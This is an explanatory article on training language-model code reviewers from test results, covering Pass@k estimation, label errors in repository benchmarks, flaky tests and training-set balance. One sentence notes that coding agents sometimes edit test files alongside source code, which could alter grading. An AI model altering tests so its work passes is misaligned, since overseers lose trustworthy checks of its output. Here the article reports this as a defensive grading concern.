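# Training language models on test results to review code and pick the best of several solutions

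## What a code reviewer model does and why it is needed

A language model that writes code can attempt the same task many times, and its attempts differ. Suppose a developer runs a coding agent (a language model that can read files, run commands and edit code) eight times on one bug report from a large repository and gets eight patches. Two fix the bug. The other six look plausible on a quick reading but have faults. For example, one breaks an older feature, and another handles only the example in the report. With a good set of tests for this bug, a computer could check all eight patches and reject the bad ones. No such tests exist yet, because nobody has fixed this bug before, so somebody has to read the patches and choose one.

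A code reviewer model takes over that reading. It is a language model that receives a task and one or more candidates, which are solutions sampled for that task, and judges them without seeing test results. Researchers also call it a critic, a verifier or a reward model. Developers can train one because past tasks often have tests. Running an old candidate against those tests gives it an execution label, which is pass, fail, or the share of tests passed. The reviewer learns from many labelled candidates, and the developer then applies it to new candidates that have no label.

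### Pass@k and Best@k

Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled candidates is correct, and Best@k is the share for which the candidate selected from those k is correct. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports both and treats Pass@k as the upper bound on Best@k, since no selector can find a correct patch in a batch that contains none.

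Estimating Pass@k takes some care. The obvious method is to draw k candidates per problem and check whether any of them passes, but the result varies a lot from one run to the next. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex model, instead drew a larger number n of samples for each problem, counted the c samples that passed, and calculated

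$$\text{Pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the chance that k samples, picked at random from the n, include no correct one. With the eight patches, two of them correct, and k = 4, there are 70 ways to draw four patches, and 15 of those draws use only the six bad ones. The estimate is therefore 1 − 15/70, or about 0.79. The same calculation gives 0.25 for k = 1, 0.46 for k = 2 and 1 for k = 8. Chen and colleagues show that a simpler estimate, which treats each try as having the same one-in-four chance of success, is biased. For four tries it gives 1 − (3/4)⁴, or about 0.68. In their experiments they used 200 samples per problem for values of k up to 100.

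The formula works only if the n samples are independent attempts at the same prompt. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises using the number of test cases in a single submission as n. The resulting figure reflects how varied the tests are and gives no information about how another attempt would do.

The natural baseline for a reviewer is a random choice. In the example it is right one time in four, and averaged over many problems it does exactly as well as a single attempt, which is Pass@1. A perfect selector reaches Pass@k, so the gap between the two is the most any reviewer can gain over chance. On HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems, Chen and colleagues found that a version of Codex solved 37.7% of problems with one sample, while 77.5% had at least one correct program among 100 samples. They also tried selecting without a reviewer, by taking the program with the highest average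 log-probability per token, roughly the one most probable under Codex. This solved 44.5%, about a sixth of the way from random choice to a perfect selector.

Ranking programs by likelihood can be slightly worse than picking one at random, as Chen and colleagues found when they used total log-probability instead of the average. *Coder Reviewer Reranking for Code Generation* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2022) explains why likelihood is a poor guide. The total favours very short programs, some of which contain little more than a return statement, while the average favours long, repetitive ones. The accuracy of both rules fell as the number of samples became large. A larger batch is more likely to contain a correct program, but it is also more likely to contain one of these degenerate programs, which the rules then select.

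Trained reviewers have recovered more of the gap, at least on some tasks. Pan and colleagues' reviewer raised the success rate from 20.6% to 32.0% by choosing among sixteen attempts at each repository bug, against a ceiling of 42.8%. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) used a reviewer to choose among 32 attempts at each task in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 human-checked repository tasks. This raised the success rate of one Qwen coding model from 51.6% to 62.0%, and that of a stronger one from 67.0% to 74.6%.

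The scores of a perfect selector and of random choice both depend on how researchers build the test, so a reviewer's accuracy means little without them. *Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) gives its reviewers lists of two to five programs, of which exactly one is fully correct. On these lists a perfect selector would score 100%, and random choice scores 32.08%, the average of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5. A reviewer with 40% accuracy on such lists has learned rather little, but 40% would be close to the best possible result on a set where only 45% of problems have any correct candidate.

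### Why tests exist in training but not in use

The first reason is that a new bug has neither a fix nor tests written for it yet. Training tasks for repository repair usually have both because they come from past work. Pan and colleagues, for example, took theirs from pull requests (proposed code changes) in 11 Python projects, where developers had already written the fix and the tests. Benchmarks imitate a new bug by hiding the tests used for grading from the agent. The same problem arises with short programs. Chen and colleagues give the example of an autocomplete tool, where the user types a prompt, supplies no tests, and wants to see one suggestion rather than a hundred.

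Tests also need an environment to run in. A single-file program needs little more than an interpreter, but a repository needs all of its dependencies in compatible versions. Pan and colleagues collected 64,689 tasks from 358 repositories but built environments for only 11 of those repositories. They spent about 200 hours of human work and 10,000 CPU core-hours setting up and validating 2,438 tasks, and the packaged environments take up 6 terabytes. *SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) adds that many projects do not build or run reliably inside containers, the isolated environments normally used for this work. A research team can do the setup once, when it assembles training data, but a developer who wanted to test every suggestion would have to repeat it for each new project.

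*Fault-Aware Neural Code Rankers* (Inala, Wang et al., 2022) describes two further obstacles to running code in everyday programming. Code under active development is often incomplete, so there may be nothing to run. Generated code can also do damage, such as deleting files, so it needs a sandbox. Chen and colleagues had to build one to evaluate Codex safely.

Finally, a developer may have too few tests, so a patch can pass the visible ones and still fail on inputs they do not cover. A common response is to generate more tests automatically, but Venkatkrishna and colleagues point out that generated tests also have coverage problems, and that the right result is hard to specify for an open-ended task. Tests from real repositories can be faulty too, which affects both training labels and later use.

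Some models avoid the work of running tests but still need the tests as input. Sun and colleagues trained a model that predicts a test report instead of running the tests, and used it to choose among patches. This saves the work of building an environment, but the model's input includes the tests and a known correct patch, so it would be no use to the developer with eight patches, who has neither.

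### What a reviewer returns

Many reviewers give each candidate a score, usually an estimate of the probability that it is correct. A small classification layer added to the model can produce this score. The score can also be computed by asking the model whether the candidate is correct and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as its next word. If "yes" has probability 0.6 and "no" has 0.2, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. The selector then takes the candidate with the highest score.

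A simpler output is a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". It is easy to compare with an execution label, but it is a coarse way to choose between solutions. If the reviewer accepts three of the eight patches, the developer still has to choose among the three.

A reviewer can also name faults or work through the code in writing before giving a verdict. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) calls models that write out their judgements generative verifiers, and models that only assign scores discriminative verifiers. Discriminative verifiers take little compute to run but tend to work in a narrow domain. Written judgements are easier for people to interpret. For example, a developer who reads that a patch fails on empty input can test it on an empty input. However, generating the extra text takes more time and compute.

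The last form is a ranking, or just a choice of the best candidate in a list. The reviewers in *Aletheia* read all the programs in a list together, write out their reasoning and then give the number of the best one. To rank all the programs, Venkatkrishna and colleagues run the reviewer on every pair and count how many comparisons each program wins. Ranking eight programs this way takes 28 comparisons, while scoring them one at a time takes only eight scores.

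These forms overlap in practice. A written review may end in "yes" or "no", and the probability the model gives that word can serve as a score.

### Three ways to train a reviewer

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers show the model an input and the output it should produce, and adjust the model to reproduce that output token by token. For a reviewer, that output may be a single word taken from the execution label, or a complete written review with the right verdict.

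Preference optimisation uses pairs of outputs for the same input, such as one review whose verdict matches the test results and another that contradicts them. Training makes the better review more likely relative to the worse one, so the model learns from bad examples as well as good ones. The usual method is direct preference optimisation (DPO).

In reinforcement learning (RL), the reviewer produces its own judgements during training, and a rule gives each one a reward, such as 1 if the verdict matches the test results and 0 otherwise. Training makes judgements with higher rewards more likely, and the updated reviewer produces the next batch. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each output's reward with the rewards of other outputs the model sampled for the same prompt.

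### Early reviewers, 2022 to 2024

A trained reviewer is one of several ways to choose among programs. *Execution-Anchored Hallucination Calibration Reranking for Verilog Code Generation* (2026) sorts current methods into four groups, based on whether they use the likelihood of the code, its similarity to the specification, test results, or a language model's judgement. The reviewers of 2022 to 2024 already used quite different signals.

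Inala and colleagues, at Microsoft, built a program ranker that learned from test results. They sampled 100 programs for each training task, ran them, and trained a small model to predict the results. Besides pass or fail, some labels recorded the type of error, such as an undefined variable or a timeout, and others recorded how a wrong output differed from the expected one. These detailed labels produced better rankings than a plain correct-or-wrong label. Once trained, the ranker could rank programs without tests or execution. It raised the success rate of Codex from 26% to 39.6% on validation problems from APPS, a collection of programming tasks. Those problems were favourable because the team had chosen only ones that Codex solved at least once in 100 samples. On the ordinary test problems, the gain was much smaller, from 3.8% to 4.5%.

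*CodeRL* (Le, Wang et al., 2022) also trained a critic on test results. The critic predicted whether a program would fail to compile, hit a runtime error, fail a test or pass. It mainly helped train the coding model by giving feedback on individual tokens, whereas the tests gave only one result for the whole program. On new problems, the critic guided the search for a solution more than it chose the final answer. The system first ran the example tests in the problem statement. The critic then selected promising fragments of the programs that passed, as starting points for new attempts, and identified the failed programs most worth repairing.

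Coder-Reviewer reranking, a method from Zhang and colleagues, needs no test results or training. It uses one language model as both coder and reviewer. The coder writes programs from an instruction, and the reviewer computes how likely the original instruction is given each program. The method scores a program by multiplying this likelihood by the program's likelihood given the instruction. An almost empty program gets a low reviewer likelihood because it gives little hint of the instruction, but a program that merely copies the instruction into a comment can get a high one. Combining the two likelihoods offset much of the bias in each and improved accuracy by up to 17 percentage points over the coder's likelihood alone. *Pragmatic Reasoning improves LLM Code Generation* (2025) still used the method for comparison.

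*LEVER* (Ni, Iyer and colleagues, 2023) labels each training program by comparing its output with the known correct output. Its reviewer also reads the program's output when judging new candidates, so each candidate has to be run, but nobody has to know the right answer. Sometimes the output alone is enough to reject a program. For example, a query that returns the name "John" is clearly wrong if the question is how many students are in their twenties. *LEVER* scores each program by combining the reviewer's probability that it is correct with the probability the coder gave it, then adds up the scores of all programs that give the same output. On Spider, a benchmark for database queries, this reached 81.9% accuracy, compared with 77.3% for choosing the most likely program that ran without an error.

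OpenAI trained CriticGPT on human judgements. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, described each bug, and then compared critiques of the altered code. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict their ratings, then used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. CriticGPT was meant to help human raters find errors, not to select among candidate solutions. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. But it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with CriticGPT reported fewer of these than it did alone, and caught a similar number of real bugs.

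Inserting bugs into the code gave contractors a known fault to check each critique against. When McAleese and colleagues instead collected ratings on unaltered code, the contractors agreed with each other less often and the resulting critics were worse.

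## Turning test results into labels

OpenAI's contractors often disagreed about code that contained no planted bug. Test results avoid this problem because a computer can label thousands of candidate solutions by the same rule. But faulty tests, or faults in the machines that run them, can produce wrong labels, and recent audits have found many correct solutions labeled incorrect and many incorrect ones labeled correct.

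### From a candidate to a label

Labelling a repository task starts with building its environment. A team takes a snapshot of the code from before the fix, installs its dependencies, and saves everything as a container image so that every candidate runs under the same conditions. The team then checks the setup by running the tests on two patches. The reference patch, written by the project's developers, must pass, and an empty patch must fail. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran both checks without network access when they audited Pan and colleagues' SWE-Gym tasks for *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* They removed tasks whose reference patch failed, whose tests needed the network, or whose key tests gave inconsistent results. They also removed all commits after each task's starting point, since an agent could otherwise read the fix there.

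The next step is to apply the candidate to a fresh copy of the repository. Agents sometimes edit test files along with the source code, which could change the grading. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a self-modifying coding agent, discards such edits before it grades a patch (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026, *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*).

The computer then runs two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Pass-to-pass tests already pass and should still pass after the patch, which shows the patch has not broken older features. The candidate gets the label "pass" only if every test in both groups passes. Short programs need only one group, usually a list of inputs with the expected outputs.

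The result of each test is worth recording along with the overall label. Zhang and colleagues later wanted to see how old patches would have done without certain faulty checks, but they could do so for only two of their three training runs because the third had no test-by-test records. The record should also distinguish a failed test from a failed run. Ding and colleagues count a run as complete only if the container starts, the run stays within its time and memory limits, and the test output is readable. If the machine crashes, the candidate should get no label. Timeouts are harder to classify because an endless loop in the candidate's code may have caused them.

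Finally, the team removes duplicates. A model often writes the same patch several times for one task, and each extra copy would give its label more weight, even if the label is wrong. Collections can also contain the same task twice. Removing duplicate and unusable tasks in the audit left 2,265 of the 2,438 in SWE-Gym.

### Pass or fail, or a share of the tests

A pass-or-fail label is simple and matches what a developer wants from the chosen patch, but it loses a lot of information. A program that mishandles one rare input gets the same label as one that does not run, and the label doesn't show the reviewer which part is wrong.

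The share of tests passed keeps some of that information, but it can be misleading. Suppose a task has 2 fail-to-pass tests and 98 pass-to-pass tests. An empty patch gets a label of 0.98, and so does a patch that fixes the bug but fails two of the pass-to-pass tests.

*SecProbe* (Luo, Huang et al., 2026) shows the same effect on 353 synthetic repositories with planted security flaws. Its graders give up to 100 points for meeting functional and security requirements, and the repositories average 44.5 points before repair. The graded score also changes which model looks best. Kimi K3 had the highest average score under both agent setups, at 76.4 and 75.1, but GLM-5.3 completed the most repairs, at 26.9% and 28.3%. Similarly, a reviewer that learns to predict partial scores may prefer a patch that is nearly right in every respect to a riskier one that is fully correct.

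### Labels for single functions

A third option is to label each function in a program separately. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (Nechnech, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called STEP-KTODER. The paper uses the labels to train a model to write code, but the same data could be used to train a model to review code.

The method starts from a known correct solution. A language model rewrites it as several functions, and the rewrite has to pass the original tests. The model then generates unit tests for each function, and the researchers keep only those that the correct function passes and that actually check its output. They empty the function bodies, leaving the names and descriptions, and ask the coder to fill them in eight times. To label a function from one of these attempts, they replace the matching function in the correct program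 with it and run that function's unit tests. A failure therefore points to that function and not to a mistake elsewhere in the attempt.

The generated tests are fairly good, though incomplete. About 83% of the functions suitable for testing had at least one valid test. When Nechnech and colleagues altered correct functions, for example by reversing a comparison, the tests caught 92.6% of roughly 28,000 altered versions. As a better check on the labels, the researchers replaced the functions labelled wrong in failing programs with correct ones, which repaired 74.9% of the programs. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen functions repaired 32.9%, and replacing functions labelled right repaired 1.2%.

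Function labels and whole-program labels sometimes disagree. In one scheduling problem, a program passed all the original tests even though one of its functions left a necessary term out of a maximum, a mistake that the function's own tests exposed. In another problem, about matching pairs of shoes, every function was labelled correct but the program was wrong, because the only test for the key function used an empty input. Nechnech and colleagues found that keeping these disagreements in the training data helped. On the hard part of BigCodeBench, a set of practical programming tasks, the coder solved 12.8% of problems when trained with the disagreements and 11.5% when trained without them. The researchers also kept the whole-program label in the training objective, since function tests alone can miss an error like the one in the shoe problem.

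Writing and running tests for every function takes a lot of work, and one alternative is to ask a language model for the labels. Nechnech and colleagues tried this by giving GPT-5.4 mini each function with its unit tests and asking it to predict whether the function would pass. Its predictions matched the actual results for 73.2% of 88,469 functions. It recognised 94.1% of the failing functions but only 52.2% of the passing ones, so nearly all of its errors were correct functions that it labelled as faulty.

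This bias does more damage than one would expect from the overall figure, because most functions in the training data are correct. In the data for one coder, passing functions outnumbered failing ones by about 2.5 to 1. Given 250 passing and 100 failing functions, a judge with these error rates would flag about 120 of the passing functions and 94 of the failing ones as wrong, so more than half of the functions it flagged would be correct. When the researchers trained a coder on the judge's labels, its score on the hard part of BigCodeBench fell by about a quarter, below what they had achieved without function labels.

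Another way to label part of a program is to have a model finish it many times and use the fraction of finished programs that are correct. If 6 of 10 are correct, the label is 0.6. *FunPRM* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to train a reviewer that scores a program function by function. These labels are noisy because they depend on a limited number of samples and on how good the model is at finishing the program. FunPRM therefore adjusts the labels during training to make the reviewer better at predicting the test results of complete programs.

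This correction had a very small measured benefit. When choosing among eight programs for each of 131 LiveCodeBench problems, the reviewer solved 80.9% with the correction and 80.2% without it, a difference of one problem. A reviewer trained only on whole-program labels solved 79.4%, two problems fewer than the full method.

### Correct patches that fail

The audit of SWE-Gym, published in November 2026, is the most detailed study so far of errors in execution labels. These errors are either false fails, where a correct patch fails the tests, or false passes, where a wrong patch passes them.

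To find false fails, Zhang and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol read every check in the fail-to-pass tests and flag those that required something a programmer could not know from the bug report or the repository. For each flagged check, a coding agent wrote an alternative patch that followed the report but differed on that detail, then ran the tests on it. The researchers counted an error only if the alternative failed, although a model still had to judge whether the alternative was a reasonable fix.

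Of the 2,001 tasks judged, 1,091 (55%) had a test that a correct fix could fail. In about half of these, the test checked behaviour that the report did not call for. Other tests required an exact message, an unnamed interface or an arbitrary design choice. In one pandas task, for example, the report calls for a deprecation warning without giving its wording, but the test accepts only the pandas developers' wording.

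Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of the checks without seeing the models' verdicts. Both agreed that necessary information was missing for 33 of the 45 flagged checks. Among 30 unflagged checks, one researcher found the same problem in 3 and the other in 1. This suggests that the models flagged somewhat too many checks, but most of the problems they flagged were real.

False fails were most common on tasks that looked hardest. In a sample of 512 original tasks, 74% of the tasks that a 9-billion-parameter model never solved in eight attempts had a test that could fail correct code, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. This matters more for a reviewer than for a coder trained with GRPO. GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so the coder learns nothing when they all fail, but a reviewer trained on individually labelled patches would treat each failure as an example of bad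 code.

Some of the patches that failed on the faulty tasks are probably good code. Zhang and colleagues removed the disputed checks where they could and re-ran failed patches for these tasks from two training runs. Of 3,613 patches, 706 (19.5%) then passed. The real number is likely higher, because they could not remove nearly half of the disputed checks automatically.

### Wrong patches that pass

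To check for false passes, the researchers used tasks that had survived the first part of the audit. They collected 1,854 distinct candidate patches that passed all the tests, and asked both models to label each one without seeing the tests or the reference patch. A model that called a candidate wrong also had to write a counterexample, a short script meant to expose the fault. The researchers ran the script on the original code, the reference patch and the candidate. They counted a false pass only if both models called the candidate wrong and a script gave the same output on the original code and the reference patch but a different output on the candidate. This shows that the candidate changed behaviour that the reference patch did not change.

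By this rule, 484 patches (26.1%) were false passes. Of the 432 tasks that had any passing patch, 224 had at least one false pass. For example, one pandas patch passed every test but ignored an argument called "into".

The true share could be higher, because the rule finds only patches that break existing behaviour and misses incomplete fixes, and another 37.3% of the patches remained undetermined. It could also be lower, because when two human checkers looked at 15 confirmed false passes, one judged only 10 to be wrong and the other only 12. Zhang and colleagues also cite separate work on SWE-bench Verified in which stronger tests rejected a similar share, a fifth, of the patches that had passed.

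SecProbe provides another estimate, from tests designed to catch incomplete security repairs. Luo and colleagues reviewed one patch for each of their 353 tasks. A language model rated each patch from 0 to 100 in two separate calls, and a security expert looked at the 41 patches whose ratings differed by more than 20 points. Of the 100 patches that had passed the tests, the expert judged 8 to be incomplete. This is best read as a minimum, because the review procedure sent only disputed patches to the expert, who therefore never checked most of the 100.

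### How false passes distort the positive class

The audit's figures show roughly how false passes affect a reviewer's training data. Suppose a team has 1,000 distinct candidates, of which 400 pass the tests and 600 fail. For simplicity, assume that all 600 failing candidates are wrong and that 26% of the passing ones are also wrong.

The candidates labelled correct then include 296 correct patches and 104 wrong ones. The coder's true success rate is 29.6%, not the 40% calculated from the labels. About 15% of the 704 wrong patches are labelled correct.

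A reviewer with perfect judgement would reject the 104 wrong patches that are labelled correct, and each rejection would count as a mistake. Its measured accuracy would be 89.6%. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a random candidate labelled correct above a random one labelled incorrect (counting ties as half), would be 0.87. A reviewer that accepted exactly what the tests accept would score 100% and 1.0, so training on these labels favours it over the reviewer with perfect judgement.

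These labeling errors follow a pattern in which a patch fixes the reported problem but breaks something nearby that no test covers. Because such patches nearly always get the label "correct", the reviewer learns to overlook the faults that the tests miss. Random errors would do less harm, because a model can average over them to some extent.

### What cleaning changed

The two kinds of error need different repairs. For false fails, Zhang and colleagues usually added the missing requirement to the task description rather than changing the test. One task in moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services, required an exact error message. Once the description included that message, the model succeeded in seven of eight attempts, up from zero. Only 184 of 588 attempted repairs passed all the checks, and the researchers removed the remaining faulty tasks. The cleaned collection, SWE-Gym-Verified,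 has 1,087 tasks.

Adding a requirement to the description changes the task. Patches written for the original description may be reasonable answers to it and still fail the tests, so a team should sample new candidates after a repair rather than reuse the old ones.

For false passes, the researchers turned the counterexample scripts into new tests. They kept a test only if the reference patch and every other patch not identified as a false pass passed it. The resulting 493 tests covered 143 tasks and caught 264 of the 484 known false passes. On new patches from later training runs, the tests caught only about a quarter of false passes, mainly because many of the tasks had no new tests. In the example above, catching a quarter would remove 26 of the 104 wrong patches, and 21% of the patches labeled correct would still be wrong.

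Zhang and colleagues then trained the 9-billion-parameter model as a coder with GRPO, using sets of 512 tasks with similar difficulty. On 397 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the average success rate was 62.6% after training on cleaned tasks and 60.2% after training on the originals. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, the rates were 56.2% and 53.5%. Dropping the tasks that the model never solved gave no such gain on average, and adding the new tests against false passes made no clear difference. However, the benchmarks' own tests also accepted some wrong patches, so they could not show whether the coder was writing fewer wrong patches after training.

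These experiments concern coders. A reviewer might respond differently because it learns from the label on every patch. The 484 confirmed false passes can also be used to test whether a reviewer can find faults that the original tests missed.

### Unstable runs and changed environments

A label can also be wrong because a test is flaky, meaning that it can both pass and fail on the same version of the code. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) argues that reading a test is often not enough to tell that it is flaky, because the cause may lie in the environment where the test runs.

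In a well-controlled setup, flakiness can be rare. Ding and colleagues took 1,929 recorded evaluations of the Darwin Gödel Machine and reran each three times under normal conditions. Only two gave inconsistent results, both on the same task. Another 23 (1.19%) consistently differed from the original record. Seven of these followed a change in the list of required tests, and nine came from tests that needed a web address the new setup could not reach. The other seven had no clear cause and did not recur on a second machine. Rebuilding the container images changed 16 results (0.83%).

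Repeated runs are a useful check, but they do not expose every flaky test. *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce the flakiness of 137 tests that earlier research had identified as flaky. Only 62 gave inconsistent results on the new hardware, while another 61 passed every time in up to 100 runs. A team that runs each candidate three times will catch some unstable labels and miss others that appear only on a different machine.

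Making the environment more stable can also introduce errors. Ding and colleagues tested an offline setup on Go tasks where the reference patch changes a package's version. The setup stored only the packages that the reference patch needs. The reference patch passed on all 11 selected tasks, but 6 of 15 other accepted patches failed. On one task, three models had each added a version of a package that was missing from the store. All six patches passed again once the researchers added the missing packages. The researchers had chosen these tasks because the problem was likely to occur in them, so the figures do not show how common it is. In a broader sample, turning off the network without changing the stored packages did not cause any of the 59 accepted Go patches to fail.

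An environment is best tested with several different correct patches, not only the reference patch. Tests that agents write while working are a poor substitute for a proper test suite. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* that these tests contain more statements that print values than checks that can fail.

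### Labels from merged and surviving code

Many real coding sessions have no suitable tests, but they leave other evidence. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a reviewer on sessions between developers and the OpenHands coding agent. They divided the sessions into segments, each running from a user's request to the agent's report that it has finished, and tried two kinds of label.

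The first is whether the developers merged the pull request that contained the agent's work. This is easy to record but imprecise. Several segments can contribute to one pull request, and all of them get the same label, even if a later segment replaced the work of an earlier one. Developers may also fix the agent's mistakes themselves before merging.

The second is code survival, the share of a segment's code that remains in the final merged version:

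$$\text{survival} = \frac{\text{lines from the segment in the final merged change}}{\text{all lines the segment added or modified}}$$

If an agent writes 50 lines and 40 remain, survival is 0.8. This gives each segment its own label, but it still does not measure correctness. A line with an undiscovered bug can survive, and a developer may delete a correct line because the plan has changed.

Only 6% of the 151,837 segments had a merge label, and only 4% had a survival label. To use the rest, Wang and colleagues had a language model mark each segment for 24 features, such as insufficient testing or a frustrated reply from the user. The reviewer learned to predict these features together with the outcome.

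With this extra training, the reviewer reached an AUC of 0.69 for survival and 0.58 for merging. Wang and colleagues conclude that survival is the better label, but the evidence is mixed. They tested each reviewer on the outcome it was trained to predict, so the two numbers come from different tests. Without the 24 features, the figures were almost equal, at 0.65 and 0.64. The AUC for survival also fell to 0.54 when the researchers counted code with at least 50% survival as a success, instead of only code that survived in full.

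Wang and colleagues also trained a reviewer only on SWE-Gym trajectories, without any real-world sessions. Its AUC was 0.48 for merging and 0.45 for survival, slightly worse than guessing. They take this as evidence that passing tests differs from producing work that developers keep. They may be right, but the reviewer was also poor at predicting test results, which it was trained to do. On SWE-bench tasks with both passing and failing attempts, it chose a passing attempt 45.6% of the time, compared with 57.9% for random choice. Part of its failure on real sessions may therefore come from weak training and not from the labels.

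## Assembling the training set

After labeling the candidates, a team has to choose which ones to train the reviewer on. Shum and colleagues trained two early reviewers on 20,000 trajectories each. Both improved selection by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points, but their AUCs differed by 0.095. The two training sets differed in the ratio of correct to incorrect trajectories, the coding models that produced them, and the collections the tasks came from, so this comparison can't show which choice mattered.

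In later experiments the same team changed one thing at a time. They fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer yes or no after reading a trajectory, then had it choose among 32 attempts at each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The attempts came from two coding models, Qwen3-Coder-Flash and the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max. One percentage point of Best@32 is five tasks, and each figure comes from a single set of 32 attempts per task. A difference of about a point may therefore be due to chance.

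### Which coding models supply the candidates

A reviewer can train on solutions from the coder whose work it will later judge (on-policy data) or from other coders (off-policy data). On-policy data contain the kinds of mistakes the reviewer will see in use. Off-policy data add other styles and, if the other coders are stronger, correct solutions to harder problems.

Pan and colleagues had 443 successful off-policy trajectories from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 875 successful on-policy trajectories from the Qwen model they had fine-tuned as their own coder. They included as many failures as successes from each group, for a total of 2,636 trajectories. With eight attempts per task, a reviewer trained on this mixture reached a success rate of about 27%, compared with 20.6% for a single attempt. A reviewer trained only on the off-policy trajectories levelled off at about 22%. Training only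 on the on-policy trajectories gave a moderate improvement.

The amount of data may explain part of this gap. A balanced set built from 443 successes has at most 886 examples, a third the size of the mixture.

Shum and colleagues found a smaller effect. Their on-policy data came from the coder the reviewer would judge, either Flash or Max, and their off-policy data came from Claude Sonnet 4. Mixing the two gave the highest AUC for both coders: 0.804 for Flash (against 0.785 with on-policy data alone and 0.778 with off-policy data alone) and 0.751 for Max (against 0.727 and 0.728). The mixture also gave the highest Best@32 for Flash (59.6%, against 58.6% and 58.2%), but the lowest for Max (70.2%, against 71.0% and 70.6%). A mixture is a sensible default, but in this experiment the evidence for it is mainly the higher AUC.

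Mixing coders can also create a shortcut. If most correct candidates come from a strong coder and most incorrect ones from a weak coder, the reviewer can do well in training by recognising the strong coder's style. This doesn't help when all the candidates for a bug come from one model. Taking equal numbers of successes and failures from each coder removes most of the benefit of recognising style. Venkatkrishna and colleagues go further and fill each list of candidates with programs by a single model.

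Another option is to give the reviewer an identifier for the coder whose work it is reviewing. *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (2025) trained a critic on successive versions of a coding agent and included the version's identifier in the critic's input. For a coder missing from the training data, such as GPT-4o, the researchers used a new identifier.

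The models that write the training programs can be weaker than the model whose programs the reviewer will judge. Venkatkrishna and colleagues trained reviewers on programs from models with 6.7 to 9 billion parameters. Their best reviewer chose the correct program in 88.0% of new lists of candidate programs from those models, and in 83.7% of lists from larger models in the same families.

### How many candidates to keep from each problem

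Repeated sampling produces many correct solutions to easy problems and few to hard ones. If a team keeps them all, most of the correct examples come from easy problems. When training reviewer models for MoatlessTools, an agent with a fixed workflow, Pan and colleagues therefore kept at most two correct solutions per problem and then drew an equal number of incorrect ones.

Their evidence for a cap of two successes per problem is thin and comes from training a coder. A 7-billion-parameter coder solved 9.0% of 300 tasks with a cap of one, 9.7% with two, 7.7% with three and 9.3% with no cap. The cap of two led to only one more solved task than no cap, but it reduced the training data from 172 trajectories to 62, which saved computation without visibly hurting performance.

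When the coder had more successful trajectories than the cap allowed, the ones with the fewest steps were kept. This rule is reasonable for training a coder but would be a poor one for training a reviewer, which could learn to treat short trajectories as correct.

A fixed cap is unnecessary when there are plenty of problems. For *SWE-Critix*, Hu and Chong (2026) started with 258,000 trajectories on 51,000 issues, about five per issue, and 60% of the trajectories passed the tests. For the main part of their training set, they kept every failure, then cycled through the issues, adding one success from each at a time, until there were as many successes as failures. This spreads the successes over as many issues as possible.

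### The ratio of correct to incorrect

Shum and colleagues varied the ratio of correct to incorrect trajectories from 2:1 to 1:8 while holding the total number fixed. They had too few correct trajectories to go above 2:1.

| Correct : incorrect | AUC, Flash | Best@32, Flash | AUC, Max | Best@32, Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.805 | 62.0% | 0.755 | 71.0% |
| 1:1 | 0.782 | 60.8% | 0.734 | 70.2% |
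| 1:2 | 0.789 | 61.0% | 0.736 | 69.4% |
| 1:4 | 0.789 | 61.6% | 0.742 | 71.8% |
| 1:8 | 0.778 | 60.2% | 0.738 | 70.6% |

They adopted the 2:1 ratio, which has the highest AUC for both coders. The ratio made little difference to selection. The best and worst ratios differ by 9 tasks for Flash and 12 for Max, results don't rise or fall steadily with the ratio, and 1:4 did best for Max. The ratio had its clearest effect on calibration, which was much worse at 1:8. This is probably partly because a reviewer trained mostly on failures tends to predict failure, while these coders succeed on more than half of their attempts.

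In *Dockerless*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026) allow up to four incorrect examples for each correct one. They credit this rule to Shum and colleagues, whose own default is to use more correct examples than incorrect ones.

### A worked example

Suppose a team samples 8 candidates for each of 100 issues. Every candidate fails on 35 issues, every candidate passes on 10, and the results are mixed on the other 55. For simplicity, assume that three candidates pass and five fail on each mixed issue. The team then has 165 + 80 = 245 passing candidates and 275 + 280 = 555 failing ones.

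If the team keeps at most two correct candidates per issue, it has 110 from the mixed issues and 20 from the issues where every candidate passed. The ratio of correct to incorrect candidates then determines how many incorrect ones the team can use.

| Candidates kept | Correct | Incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 245 | 555 | 800 |
| At most two correct per issue | 130 | 555 | 685 |
| With the cap, at 1:4 | 130 | 520 | 650 |
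| With the cap, at 1:1 | 130 | 130 | 260 |
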